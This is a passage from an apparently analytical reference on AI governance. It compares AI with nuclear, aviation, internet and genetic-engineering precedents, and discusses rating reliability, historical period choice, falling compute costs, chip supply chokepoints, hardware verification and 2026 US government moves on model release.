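| Non-domination | Can affected people and states challenge decisions? | Strained | Five nuclear powers hold permanent Security Council seats |
| Subsidiarity | Do decisions happen at the right level? | Strong | The IAEA verifies, while states regulate their own plants |
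| Institutional resilience | Does the arrangement keep working under stress? | Adequate | It survived North Korea's withdrawal, but detection does not guarantee correction |

Most of these are features of the regime. The exception is accountability, which is rated "strong" partly because inspectors can measure uranium. Rost argues that this strength would not carry over to AI, so copying the rating into a comparison with AI would leave out the most important qualification.

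Rost flags three ratings as borderline, none of them for the IAEA. The EU AI Act's subsidiarity and resilience could both be rated "strained" instead of "adequate", because many member states had not named the authorities they were supposed to, and most of the Act's new institutions are untested. Subsidiarity might not apply to the companies' voluntary commitments, since it assumes a hierarchy of public authorities.

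Rost accepts that another analyst could lower two more ratings: medical device regulation from strong to adequate on accountability, and the companies' commitments from strained to failing on corrigibility. The corrigibility rating is uncertain because the scale's definitions overlap. An arrangement is strained if correction happens mainly through voluntary or internal action, and failing if no external mechanism exists. The commitments meet both descriptions, so the scale needs a rule for choosing between them.

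The IAEA's accountability looks borderline too. A strong rating requires working information channels and demonstrated enforcement, but Rost notes that consequences for Iran took decades, and inspectors have since lost most of their access there.

The flagged ratings could change one of Rost's comparisons. Rost counts how many dimensions are strained or failing in each arrangement, and finds three for the EU AI Act and four for Britain's institute. This fits the idea that governance comes under more strain as AI becomes more capable. If the Act's two borderline ratings became strained, its count would rise to five, more than the institute's. Rost warns that these two cases do not make a pattern, and presents the findings as hypotheses for independent raters to test.

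### Measuring agreement

The obvious way to compare two raters is to count how often they agree, but they can agree often by luck. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, corrects for this with

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In one of Krippendorff's examples, two people each answer yes or no about ten items. They agree on six and disagree on four, so observed disagreement is 0.4. Together they gave 14 noes and 6 yeses. Pairing those 20 answers at random would give a mismatch with probability 2 × 14 × 6 / (20 × 19), or about 0.442. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.4/0.442, or about 0.095, which means that agreement on 60 per cent of the items is hardly better than chance in this example.

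The same calculation gives a rough idea of how closely a second rater might agree with Rost. Suppose the second rater differed only on the five ratings that Rost concedes are doubtful, and marked one of these, subsidiarity for the voluntary commitments, as not applicable. The two raters would then disagree on four of the 35 ratings left to compare, so observed disagreement would be about 0.114. Given how often they use each grade, chance disagreement would be about 0.699 and alpha about 0.84.

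Content analysts often accept an alpha of 0.8, so the 0.84 in this imaginary test would pass. But the second rater's scores would reverse the order of the EU AI Act and Britain's institute. A conclusion that depends on a few borderline ratings can change even when overall alpha is high. A real second rater would probably disagree about other ratings too, which would bring alpha below 0.84.

This version of alpha treats all disagreements alike. Rost's grades are ranked, so it would make more sense to use a version that counts a disagreement between "strong" and "failing" as bigger than one between "strong" and "adequate". In another of Krippendorff's examples, with four raters, alpha rises from 0.743 to 0.815 when the calculation accounts for ranking.

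Correcting for chance agreement is especially important when one answer is rare. In Koremenos's project, at least two trained coders score each treaty independently, and they disagree on about 4 per cent of the quantitative questions on average. That may be excellent agreement, but if the questions were all yes-or-no and only 3 per cent of the answers were yes, coders answering at random in those proportions would disagree on only about 6 per cent. The figure also comes from questions about treaty design, many of which coders can answer from the text. Koremenos says that identifying the underlying cooperation problem is much less straightforward, and a matrix of AI precedents usually needs that kind of judgement.

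### Experts with different standards

Two experts can see a case the same way and still score it differently. The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), at the University of Gothenburg, usually asks about five experts to rate each country in each year on questions such as how far the state respects freedom from political killings. The answers run from 0 (not respected) to 4 (fully respected), with a description of each level. Even with these descriptions, Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026) warn in *The V–Dem Measurement Model* that one expert's "somewhat" may be another's "mostly".

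Their model assumes that each country has a true value on a continuous scale, which each expert perceives with some error:

perceived value = true value + error

The expert then turns the perceived value into a grade using personal cut-off points. For example, two hypothetical countries might be equally free from political killings, each with a true value of 0.6. A strict expert gives a 3 ("mostly respected") only above 0.8, while a lenient one gives it above 0.5. If the strict expert rates the first country and the lenient expert rates the second, the first gets a 2 and the second a 3.

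An ordinary average cannot correct for differences in strictness between experts, because it treats a strict expert's 2 and a lenient expert's 2 as the same judgement. V-Dem's model estimates each expert's cut-off points between scores and typical error. This requires experts to have rated some of the same cases, so V-Dem has some experts rate several countries and also asks experts to rate invented cases called anchoring vignettes. If one expert consistently gives lower scores than others for the same vignettes, the model can treat that expert as stricter. Users of the data get a best estimate for each country and year, with a range of uncertainty.

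If a nuclear specialist scores the nuclear cases in a matrix of AI precedents and a computer scientist scores AI, any difference in the scores might come from their different standards. Both could first score the same vignette, such as a building where inspectors can count the machines but cannot see what those machines are doing. If the specialist gives it a 1 and the computer scientist a 2, they should discuss their standards before comparing the nuclear cases with AI.

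A table of 36 cells has too little data for V-Dem's full model to estimate each rater's cut-off points reliably. Publishing the raters' scores side by side would be more useful. Even if the raters agreed completely, the scores could still be wrong, because they might all have read the same misleading account of nuclear history.

No published matrix comparing AI with earlier governance precedents appears to report scores from several independent raters. *Beyond Training* used two raters, but they rated seven methods of governing AI rather than precedents. Its author and a second person used the same four-point scale, which runs from methods that developers could deploy now to speculative ones. The author sealed the first set of ratings before seeing the second, and recorded in advance how the second rater might differ. The second rater received descriptions of the seven methods but not the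 paper or its author's ratings.

The same procedure would suit a matrix of precedents, preferably with at least two raters who did not help choose the dimensions. The raters could score access and physical measurability separately, and explain any entry where their scores differ by more than one grade. If they agreed about uranium and aircraft but not about AI, the table could still help compare the precedents with one another, but any ranking of their similarity to AI would depend on whose AI scores the author used.

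## Which period of a technology's history to compare with AI

Iran's enriched uranium went from closely monitored to unmonitored in about a year. Most precedents change more slowly, but each score in a matrix still describes a precedent at a particular time, and an author can sometimes change the verdict by choosing a different date.

Vermeer explicitly dates one cell, the "no" for genetic engineering under dual use, which describes policy in 1975. With that "no", genetic engineering ties with nuclear technology and encryption as the best match for accessible AI on controllable hardware. Changing it to "yes" makes genetic engineering match on all four rows and become the only best match, even though the description of AI stays the same.

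The "yes" is easy to defend for the present, and perhaps even for 1975, since Vaynman and Volpe treat biotechnology after about 1953 as hard to distinguish from weapons work. Vermeer's "no" also depends on scope, because another footnote separates biological weapons from the DNA research discussed at Asilomar.

The internet column also depends on which period it describes. Vermeer scores the internet as posing no safety or security risk, but notes that such concerns arose "only much later", for example over connections to critical infrastructure. The entry for barriers, "decreasing over time", covers several dates. If the column described today's internet, with security risks and low barriers, it too would match accessible AI on all four rows. There is therefore a single best match only if one column is updated and the other isn't; updating both produces another tie.

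### Nuclear technology in 1946 and after 1970

People who cite the nuclear precedent usually mean the IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) instead examines the period from 1943 to 1951, when governments tried and failed to agree on something much more ambitious.

The most detailed plan was the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946, which American officials and scientists wrote for the State Department. They thought inspections alone would not be enough, so they proposed a United Nations authority that would own all fissionable raw materials and carry out every dangerous activity itself. The authority would spread its plants across several countries, so that no state would be left far behind if the arrangement collapsed.

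Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the official American plan in June 1946, revised the proposal to return mining and refining to private industry and remove the Security Council veto on atomic matters. His plan would begin with a survey of Soviet resources, and the United States would give up its bombs only at the end. The Soviet Union replied with a plan to keep the veto and destroy all atomic weapons within three months of a treaty taking effect. In December, ten countries voted for the American plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

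Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin was committed to building a bomb and opposed foreign inspectors, and any monitoring thorough enough to satisfy the United States would probably have looked like a threat to the Soviet Union.

The later record of nuclear governance is much better. AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* reprints Rosenthal and Stern's account of how several tools work together to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, suppliers may export nuclear material only if the recipient accepts inspections. American allies also have less reason to build a bomb because the United States already protects them. Of the nine states that now have nuclear weapons, only three acquired them after the treaty took effect in 1970.

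The table scores both periods on the six usual dimensions. The entries are this reference's own judgements.

| Dimension | Nuclear, 1946 | Nuclear, since 1970 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiability | Low | High for declared material | Low with today's access |
| Physical chokepoint | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| State or private control | State monopoly | Mostly state, with private power companies | Private |
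| Pace of change | Fast | Slow | Fast |
| Diffusion | One leader, with a rival a few years behind | Slow spread over decades | A few leaders, with rivals months behind |
| Type of harm | Sudden and already demonstrated | Sudden and already demonstrated | Disputed |

If the diffusion entries for 1946 and 2026 count as a match, frontier AI matches the nuclear technology of 1946 on four dimensions and that of the treaty period on only one. The closer precedent is the earlier period, when governments failed to agree.

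People who disagree about the nuclear precedent are sometimes comparing AI with different periods of nuclear history. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* compares AI with the later non-proliferation regime and objects that even the crudest nuclear weapon transforms a state's position, while AI's strategic value is a matter of degree. A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *you need to know about the baruch plan*, places AI at a crossroads like the one in the 1940s. *Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, uses two periods. It takes the Baruch Plan of the 1940s as evidence that countries resist giving up sovereignty, and the missile agreements of the 1970s as evidence that bitter rivals can still cooperate.

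Some comparisons mix periods without saying so. In listing how nuclear technology differs from AI, Zaidi and Dafoe include easier verification, for example of nuclear tests and long-range missile deployments. They also include the point that more nuclear weapons add little once a state can retaliate after any attack. But long-range missiles and secure retaliation both came after 1951, when the period they study ends. During that period, the United States could see so little of the Soviet programme that the first Soviet test, in August 1949, surprised most US intelligence and military planners.

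An author also has to decide whether to score a past technology by what people knew at the time or by what is known now. In 1946 experts believed that they could "denature" fissionable material to make it useless for bombs, which turned out to be impossible. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union lacked the high-grade uranium to build a bomb quickly, but this chokepoint was weaker than he believed. Since nobody has hindsight about AI, a fair comparison would score 1946 by what people could reasonably have known then and record later corrections separately. The corrections are also useful because they show how wrong confident early scores can be.

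### Aviation and the internet

In 1919, sixteen years after the first powered flight, states signed a convention in Paris that recognised each country's sovereignty over its own airspace and set common rules for aircraft. The United States never ratified it. People also feared bombing, and between the wars Winston Churchill was among those who wanted airpower under international control. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* describes this as one of the few broad campaigns to limit a technology because it seemed dangerous in itself. Zaidi and Dafoe consider these efforts the next best analogy after early nuclear control.

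In 1944, 52 states signed the Chicago Convention, which led to ICAO. They agreed on technical cooperation but not on a general exchange of commercial flying rights, so countries had to negotiate most of those rights in pairs. Today nearly every state belongs to ICAO, and civil aviation has been extremely safe for decades.

A matrix that scores only today's aviation would probably list "accidents" as the type of harm, but in the 1920s and 1930s many people would have listed "the destruction of cities". States succeeded in regulating civil aircraft but never put their air forces under international control, so the aviation precedent covers only the part of the problem that they solved. It is a reasonable model for shared AI safety standards but gives little reason for optimism about an AI race.

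The main dividing line in the internet's history is the 1995 handover to private operators. Before then, the American government was an important early customer, federal agencies shared the cost of common infrastructure, and researchers who were used to open publication wrote the standards. Afterwards, commercial providers grew and then consolidated.

AI resembles the later internet in being controlled by private companies, but the open standards process that people want to copy developed earlier, with public money and few commercial rivals. The process survived the shift to private control in 1995, which shows that it can work among competing companies. Its survival is weaker evidence that competing companies would create such a process, and an AI standards body would have to start among firms that already guard their methods.

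### Four rules for matching dates

A researcher could choose the period to compare with AI in 2026 by matching years since invention, how widely people use the technology, how well scientists understand its risks, or how far regulation has developed. The table dates nuclear technology from the discovery of fission in 1938, aviation from 1903, and the internet from the publication of its core protocol in 1974. The last three rows are rough judgements.

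| Matching rule | Nuclear technology | Aviation | Internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years since invention, with AI starting in 1956 | 2008 | 1973 | 2044 |
| Years since invention, with AI starting in 2022 | 1942 | 1907 | 1978 |
| Spread of use | No match | Today | 2000s |
| Scientific understanding | About 1946 | 1920s | 1980s |
| State of regulation | 1946 to 1957 | Just before 1919 | Mid-1990s |

Matching technologies by years since invention is the weakest rule. AI became an organised research field in the 1950s, but the current wave of public interest began with ChatGPT in 2022. Choosing one starting point over the other shifts every comparison date by 66 years, and one of the resulting dates for the internet is still in the future. The rule also assumes that technologies develop at the same speed.

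When periods are matched by how widely a technology has spread, the closest match depends on what is counted. People use AI products around the world, and no period of nuclear history resembles that. The ability to build frontier models is concentrated in two countries, so its nearest nuclear match is around 1950, when the United States and the Soviet Union had the bomb and Britain had not yet tested one.

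The level of scientific understanding favors comparing AI today with an early period of all three precedents, because researchers still disagree about how serious AI's risks are and often cannot explain why a model behaves as it does. The state of regulation also favors an early period for nuclear technology and aviation. AI has some national and regional laws and a UN scientific panel, but no international inspectorate. Nuclear technology was in a similar position between 1946 and 1957, and Röhrlich notes that it took more than a decade after the war to build the first international nuclear authority.

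The best rule for choosing a period depends on what the matrix is for. An author predicting whether states will agree to create a regime should choose the period when the earlier technology was about as regulated as AI is now, because negotiators in both cases face the same decision. An author borrowing the design of an inspectorate needs the period when the inspectorate was working, and an account of what it took to reach that point.

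Even the regulation rule doesn't account for relations between rival powers. Boudreaux, whose work Hatz reviews, argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading further. Two technologies could be at the same stage of regulation while only one has rivals in that position.

### The Collingridge dilemma and the regimes that survived

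The date matters so much partly because a technology is easiest to change before anyone can see its effects, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma. The British scholar David Collingridge, who described it in 1980, argued that change becomes difficult later because people and companies have an interest in keeping the technology as it is. Vermeer gives the example of the internet's system for looking up addresses. If its designers had built it differently at the start, authoritarian governments might have found censorship harder, but changing it now is difficult.

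Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, find that scholars cite the dilemma more readily than they engage with Collingridge's work. In its strictest form, the dilemma would make good regulation impossible at any date. *Social Control of Technological Risks* replies that industrial democracies have controlled many risks well. Even a new technology may do harm in familiar ways. Regulators let millions of polluting cars onto the roads before acting, but they understood the pollutants and eventually caught up. The risks of nuclear power and civil aviation were complicated but easier to control, because engineers could build in several layers of protection and competent organisations ran a limited number of plants or highly standardised aircraft.

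Collingridge thought nuclear power showed the dilemma most strongly. Anyone filling in a matrix in 1980, a year after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, might well have scored it as unmanageable. *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts nuclear power as a success, with no projected radiation deaths from that accident. It estimates about 35 deaths soon after Chernobyl, the worst accident, and 4,000 early deaths from cancer. It compares this with about 13,200 deaths from American coal power in 2010 alone.

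The same article finds that risks are harder to manage when they work through newly identified mechanisms, depend heavily on how people respond, or come from broad and poorly defined capabilities. AI seems to have all three problems. Like nuclear power, however, frontier AI has the advantage that its riskiest work happens in relatively few facilities.

Mature regimes are therefore a biased sample. They are the cases in which people escaped the dilemma, and they have had decades to train inspectors and correct mistakes. Comparing a young technology like AI with them makes it look unusually hard to govern. The comparison can also make a new institution look too easy to build, because the sample, like the regime databases, leaves out failures. The Baruch Plan and the campaign for international airpower, which failed, belong in the table because a table of successes can't show whether the failures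 had the same features.

### Scoring each precedent twice

A practical remedy is to score every precedent both at the first serious attempt to agree on rules, whether or not it succeeded, and at the present day. The first date would be 1946 for nuclear technology, 1919 for aviation, and 1975 for genetic engineering. The internet never had a comparable negotiation, so an author could use the years just before the handover of 1995.

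One objection to letting the analyst choose between two dates for each precedent is that an advocate could search for the combination that favours a preferred precedent. Four precedents allow 2⁴ = 16 combinations, and six allow 64.

That would be a serious problem if the author published only one combination. But an author who uses a single date per precedent has already chosen one, usually without saying so. Publishing all of them removes the choice and shows which verdicts depend on it. Vermeer's table provides a small test, using the published and present-day versions of the genetic engineering and internet columns:

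| Columns updated to the present | Frontier AI | Open-weight AI | Accessible AI on controllable hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nuclear | Encryption | Nuclear, encryption and genetic engineering tie |
| Genetic engineering | Nuclear | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
| Internet | Nuclear | Encryption | Internet |
| Both | Nuclear | Encryption | Genetic engineering and internet tie |

The best matches for frontier and open-weight AI are the same in every row. For accessible AI, four combinations produce four different best matches. An author who used only one combination could have reported any of them, and the table gives no good reason to prefer one.

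Even with fixed dates, some scores depend on judgment. Someone who thinks the consolidation of internet providers has raised the barriers again could score that cell "yes", and today's internet would then match frontier AI as closely as nuclear technology does. Using independent raters guards against that kind of disagreement better than adding more dates.

Two periods in the history of one technology are also not independent cases. The nuclear regime of the 1970s, for example, grew partly out of the failures of the 1940s. Because the period they study is close to a single case, Zaidi and Dafoe recommend studying how decision makers formed beliefs and responded to information rather than relying mainly on the outcome.

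The AI column also needs a date. Hatz found that earlier studies tended to compare AI with the nuclear discoveries and plans of the 1940s, while more recent ones often compare it with the IAEA and later treaties. Hatz suggests that AI may be developing so quickly that the most relevant analogy changes before researchers can finish studying it.

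## How AI's own scores change as compute gets cheaper and states step in

Comparisons between AI and nuclear technology usually depend on AI's need for scarce chips and very large data centres. Developers need fewer chips each year to build a model of a given standard, which makes AI less like nuclear technology, so a score that was right in 2023 may be wrong by 2026. The role of governments is changing too, as the American order against Anthropic's models in June 2026 showed, and their intervention makes the comparison slightly stronger.

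### Why the same capability gets cheaper

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train or run a model. Training a model to a given level of ability gets cheaper when a dollar buys more compute, or when developers find ways to get the same result with less of it.

Hardware price-performance is the amount of compute a dollar buys. Epoch AI divided the combined performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 by their cost, and found growth of about 49 per cent a year (90 per cent confidence interval: 36 to 66 per cent). Growth was only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then roughly 100 per cent a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. These figures use the peak speeds on manufacturers' specification sheets, and real performance can be quite different.

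Algorithmic efficiency describes how much compute developers need to reach a given performance. Better algorithms and cheaper hardware together cut the cost of training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023). The cost fell nearly fourfold a year.

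Estimates of algorithmic efficiency for language models vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes three estimates of roughly three- or fourfold improvement a year, including a guess by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. But one of them, from *The Price of Progress* (2025), measures the compute needed to run models, so it can't be used to check estimates of training compute. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at the models that reached each level of ability with the least training compute, and gets the much higher figure in its title. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, Anson Ho guesses that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

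Ho puts little trust in any particular number, because companies often keep their training compute secret, ability tests go out of date quickly, and developers can tune models to do well on them. Ho also suspects that much of the saving comes from better training data, some of it produced by stronger models, and from methods that save more in larger training runs. In one experiment, the transformer design behind today's language models was about six times as efficient as an older design in a small run, and 26 times as efficient in a run thirty times larger.

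Either explanation would matter for governance. If the biggest savings appear only in very large runs, small developers gain less than the headline rate suggests. If followers save money by learning from a stronger model's output, someone else must first pay for that model.

A fourfold annual fall in cost is a fairly cautious assumption for hardware and algorithms together. With hardware improving by 49 per cent a year, algorithms need to improve only 2.7 times a year, which is near the bottom of Ho's range. A capability that costs $100 million to train today would cost $25 million after one year. After five years it would cost

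$100,000,000 / 4⁵ = $100,000,000 / 1,024 ≈ $98,000

Ho's central guess for algorithmic progress implies that the same capability would cost less than $150 after five years, which is hard to believe. Ho has similar doubts, since a tenfold gain each year would imply a million-fold gain over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, whose designs are not very different. These rates are probably safer for forecasting a year or two ahead than five. The calculation also covers only compute, but leading companies spend billions of dollars on data, and developers need skilled engineers.

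### Followers catch up with old models while leaders build new ones

Pilz and colleagues describe the performance of a model as

p = f_a(f_h(i))

where i is the money spent on training compute, f_h converts money into compute, and f_a converts compute into performance. Both functions improve over time. The access effect is that a given performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given amount of money buys better performance, which also helps the developers who spend the most.

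Suppose a company spends $1 billion on a training run and a university spends $1 million. If the cost of training a given model falls fourfold a year, the university could match the company's present model in about five years. By then, though, the company's $1 billion would buy the equivalent of about a thousand times as much training compute as it does today, so the university would be as far behind as before. If the company also doubled its spending every year, it would outspend the university 32,000 to one by then.

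The chokepoint score can therefore stay high for the newest models while it falls for any particular capability. States in a race worry about who has the best model, so they need the score for the newest models. For misuse, the score for a particular capability matters more, because an older model may still be enough to help someone make a biological weapon. The nuclear chokepoint has weakened much less. Enriching uranium has become cheaper, but a bomb still needs kilograms of fissile material.

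Pilz and colleagues describe some exceptions. Leaders lose their advantage when a task has a ceiling, as in reading handwritten digits, where accuracy has been above 99 per cent since the early 2000s. Leaders could also use their better models for defence, such as by finding software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. This might not work in biotechnology, where attackers may have a large advantage. They conclude that overseeing the biggest spenders can address the most severe risks "at least for a time".

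Compute thresholds in regulation have the same problem. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. Epoch AI publishes estimates of training compute alongside scores on its capabilities index, which combines many tests:

| Model | Released | Training operations | Compared with the EU threshold | Index score |
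|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Above | 126 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | Below | 141 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | Below | 148 |

The threshold covers the weakest of the three models but not the other two, which anyone can download. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests adjusting such thresholds whenever a model reaches a given performance with less compute, which would mean lowering them. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation to raise the EU threshold to 10²⁶. A higher threshold would keep regulators focused on frontier models, but a single threshold cannot do that and also track a fixed level of danger, which would require a lower one.

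### Open-weight models shorten the wait

People can get a capability before they can afford to train a model that has it, because some developers release the weights of models they have already paid to train. Open-weight models still trail the best closed ones by only about four months in general ability and six to seven months in cyber capabilities. Epoch AI put the general lag at around three months in October 2025, so it has not clearly shrunk since then.

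Cheaper training cannot explain such short lags by itself. If training costs fall fourfold a year, they drop by only about 37 per cent in four months. Users of these models avoid the cost of large training runs, which the companies that release them still pay.

Running a model also takes hardware, but the amount needed falls quickly. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer's graphics card matched the frontier within a year or less. More worryingly, it reported in October 2026 that its researchers had used GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. The developers had published these fixes but not yet delivered them to users.

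Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after developers publish weights, but only if they target the right chokepoints. Chips are the obvious candidate because developers need them to train the next model.

### Who makes the chips and who owns them

The supply of advanced chips remains very concentrated. Koh's *Why is Nvidia king of the AI chip hill* (2026) reports industry estimates that Nvidia has around 80 per cent of the market for high-end data-centre chips. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) says it supplies about three-fifths of AI computing power. The second figure may be lower because it includes chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centres. Further up the supply chain, WireScreen's *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence* describes the Dutch company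 ASML as the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC as the only company making those chips at scale.

Ownership of AI compute has also become more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. An inspectorate would therefore start with a fairly short list of owners, even though many more people can use the models trained on that compute.

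China is the main exception to Nvidia's dominance. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* reports that Chinese manufacturers delivered 1.65 million AI chips as the government pushed data centres to buy domestic ones. Koh adds that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. China started from a weak position. Of 22 notable models developed exclusively in China by 2025, WireScreen counts only two that were trained on Chinese chips.

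A growing Chinese industry weakens the chokepoint for an American government acting alone. It would do less damage to an agreement that included China, because there would still be only a few manufacturers to monitor. Anyone scoring this dimension should therefore say who would use the chokepoint.

Some chips also get past existing controls. Gomes describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips before the US Justice Department broke it up in 2025. That is little compared with the roughly $60 billion that buyers spent on AI chips in the last quarter of that year, according to Epoch AI's data, but it includes only the chips investigators found.

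### What hardware can verify now

Verification tools are improving while capabilities spread. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, published in April 2026, rates 20 ways of using hardware to monitor AI, verify claims about it or enforce rules. The ratings run from currently deployable, through near-term and requiring research, to speculative. These are its ratings for five monitoring methods:

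| Method | What it could show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing and usage records | How many chips a customer used, and for how long | Deployable now |
| Software that classifies computing work | Whether a cluster is probably training AI | Deployable now if the operator cooperates |
| Electricity monitoring | Roughly how much computing a site does | Deployable now as a rough check |
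| Identity checks on large customers | Who is renting the compute | Near-term |
| Meters built into chips | How many operations a chip has performed | Requires research |

The classification software was 95 per cent accurate at identifying AI training in tests where nobody was trying to fool it. But if only 100 of 10,000 computing jobs are AI training runs, and the software is right 95 per cent of the time about both kinds of job, it flags 95 training runs and 495 other jobs, so only about one flag in six is correct. Inspectors could use the software to decide where to look, but they would need other evidence before accusing anyone.

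The tools that a treaty would need most are the least mature. They include meters in chips, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, and limits that the hardware enforces. Nvidia's H100 chips already count their own operations, but engineers designed these counters for debugging, so their counts would be weak evidence in a dispute between rival states. The paper recommends a standard like the IAEA's, under which inspectors must be able to detect tampering but the equipment need not be perfectly secure.

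Purpose-built meters would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread. If work started at the end of 2026, they would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. With costs falling fourfold a year, a capability that costs $100 million today would cost about $49,000 on the earlier date and $1,500 on the later one. The meters could help verify limits on the largest training runs of the 2030s, but they would come too late to stop people reproducing the models of 2026.

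The four-year estimate for deployment may be too pessimistic, because buyers adopt new chips quickly. In Epoch AI's sales data, the Blackwell generation rose from zero in the third quarter of 2024 to almost four-fifths of spending by the end of 2025. If manufacturers built meters into a generation that sold as quickly, most new compute could have them within a year or two, although older chips would remain in use.

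Politics may be a bigger obstacle than manufacturing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the European Union, the United States and Britain have all relied on companies' own reports of training compute, and that none has an independent technical way to check them. It also warns that by the time the missing tools are developed, chip manufacturing may no longer be concentrated enough for them to work. Even with better measuring tools, the disclosure problem from arms control would remain, since a government may refuse inspections that reveal how it uses its data centres.

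The verifiability score for large training runs should stay low with today's access. It could rise considerably if governments agreed to share billing records and electricity data, which would require no new technology. The score for older capabilities will probably keep falling, because training runs that need fewer chips are harder to notice.

### Who decides when a company can release a model

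Private companies still build the leading American models, but in 2026 the US government began to influence who could use them. Reddy's *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* describes an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June. It told national security agencies to create a classified test of models' cyber capabilities, and a framework under which developers could choose to give the government access to models for review up to 30 days before release. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that the order expressly does not authorise "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting".

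The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic followed ten days later, and the company did not restore the two models until 1 July. The Brennan Center (2026) called the ban on foreign users of one of the models, Claude Fable 5, "chaotic". Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations vetted by the federal government.

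In *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare, October 2026), Conner argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation made much the same argument in *What Should Be Done* (June 2026). A company that has watched the government take one model off the market and restrict another has a strong reason to seek approval, even if no law requires it. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, officials reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it. Outsiders therefore do not know which models it covers, or whether participating companies may also share their models with foreign governments.

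Other critics describe government intervention that is less orderly than licensing. Axios' *AI+ Government* reports case-by-case interventions without clear rules, and Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* says the order continues the administration's reliance on broad executive discretion. A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspects the action against Anthropic had more to do with the company's dispute with the administration over military uses of its models than with safety.

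"Licensing" seems a fair word for the pressure on companies but a misleading one for the rules, because an applicant for an ordinary licence can read the criteria and challenge a refusal. The evidence is also thin, since it comes mainly from two companies in one month. Conner's argument would be much weaker if a developer declined a review, released a very capable model and suffered no consequences.

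A matrix works best if it scores development and release separately. Development in the United States is still private, and none of these measures resembles the government ownership of fissionable material that Congress established in 1946. The state now partly controls release, but its control does not extend to foreign developers such as Z.ai and Moonshot AI. Stratfor warns that American restrictions could help Chinese competitors.

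### AI's scores at the end of 2026

The scores below are illustrative judgements, and the dates show how old the evidence is. The comparison omits the type of harm because neither cheaper compute nor the American measures settle the disagreement about it.

| What is scored | Score | Main evidence | Likely direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint: frontier training | High | Nvidia has around 80 per cent of the high-end market (Koh, November 2026) | Slowly down as Chinese production grows |
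| Chokepoint: a capability several years old | Low | Compute for a fixed capability falls perhaps tenfold a year (Epoch AI, February 2026) | Down |
| Diffusion | Fast | Open-weight models trail by four months in general ability (May 2026) and six to seven in cyber (October 2026), according to Epoch AI | Unclear |
| Verifiability: large training runs, today's access | Low | Useful records exist, but governments rely on companies' reports (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, April 2026) | Up if governments agree to share data |
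| Pace of change | Fast | OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 on Epoch AI's index in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026 (Epoch AI) | Unclear |
| Control of development in the United States | Private | Five companies own 71 per cent of the world's AI compute (Epoch AI, end of 2025) | Little change |
| Control of release in the United States | Mixed | Export action against Anthropic and limits on GPT-5.6 (June 2026), with an unpublished framework (Conner, October 2026) | Towards the state, if the framework lasts |

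## Whether rankings survive other weights and aggregation rules

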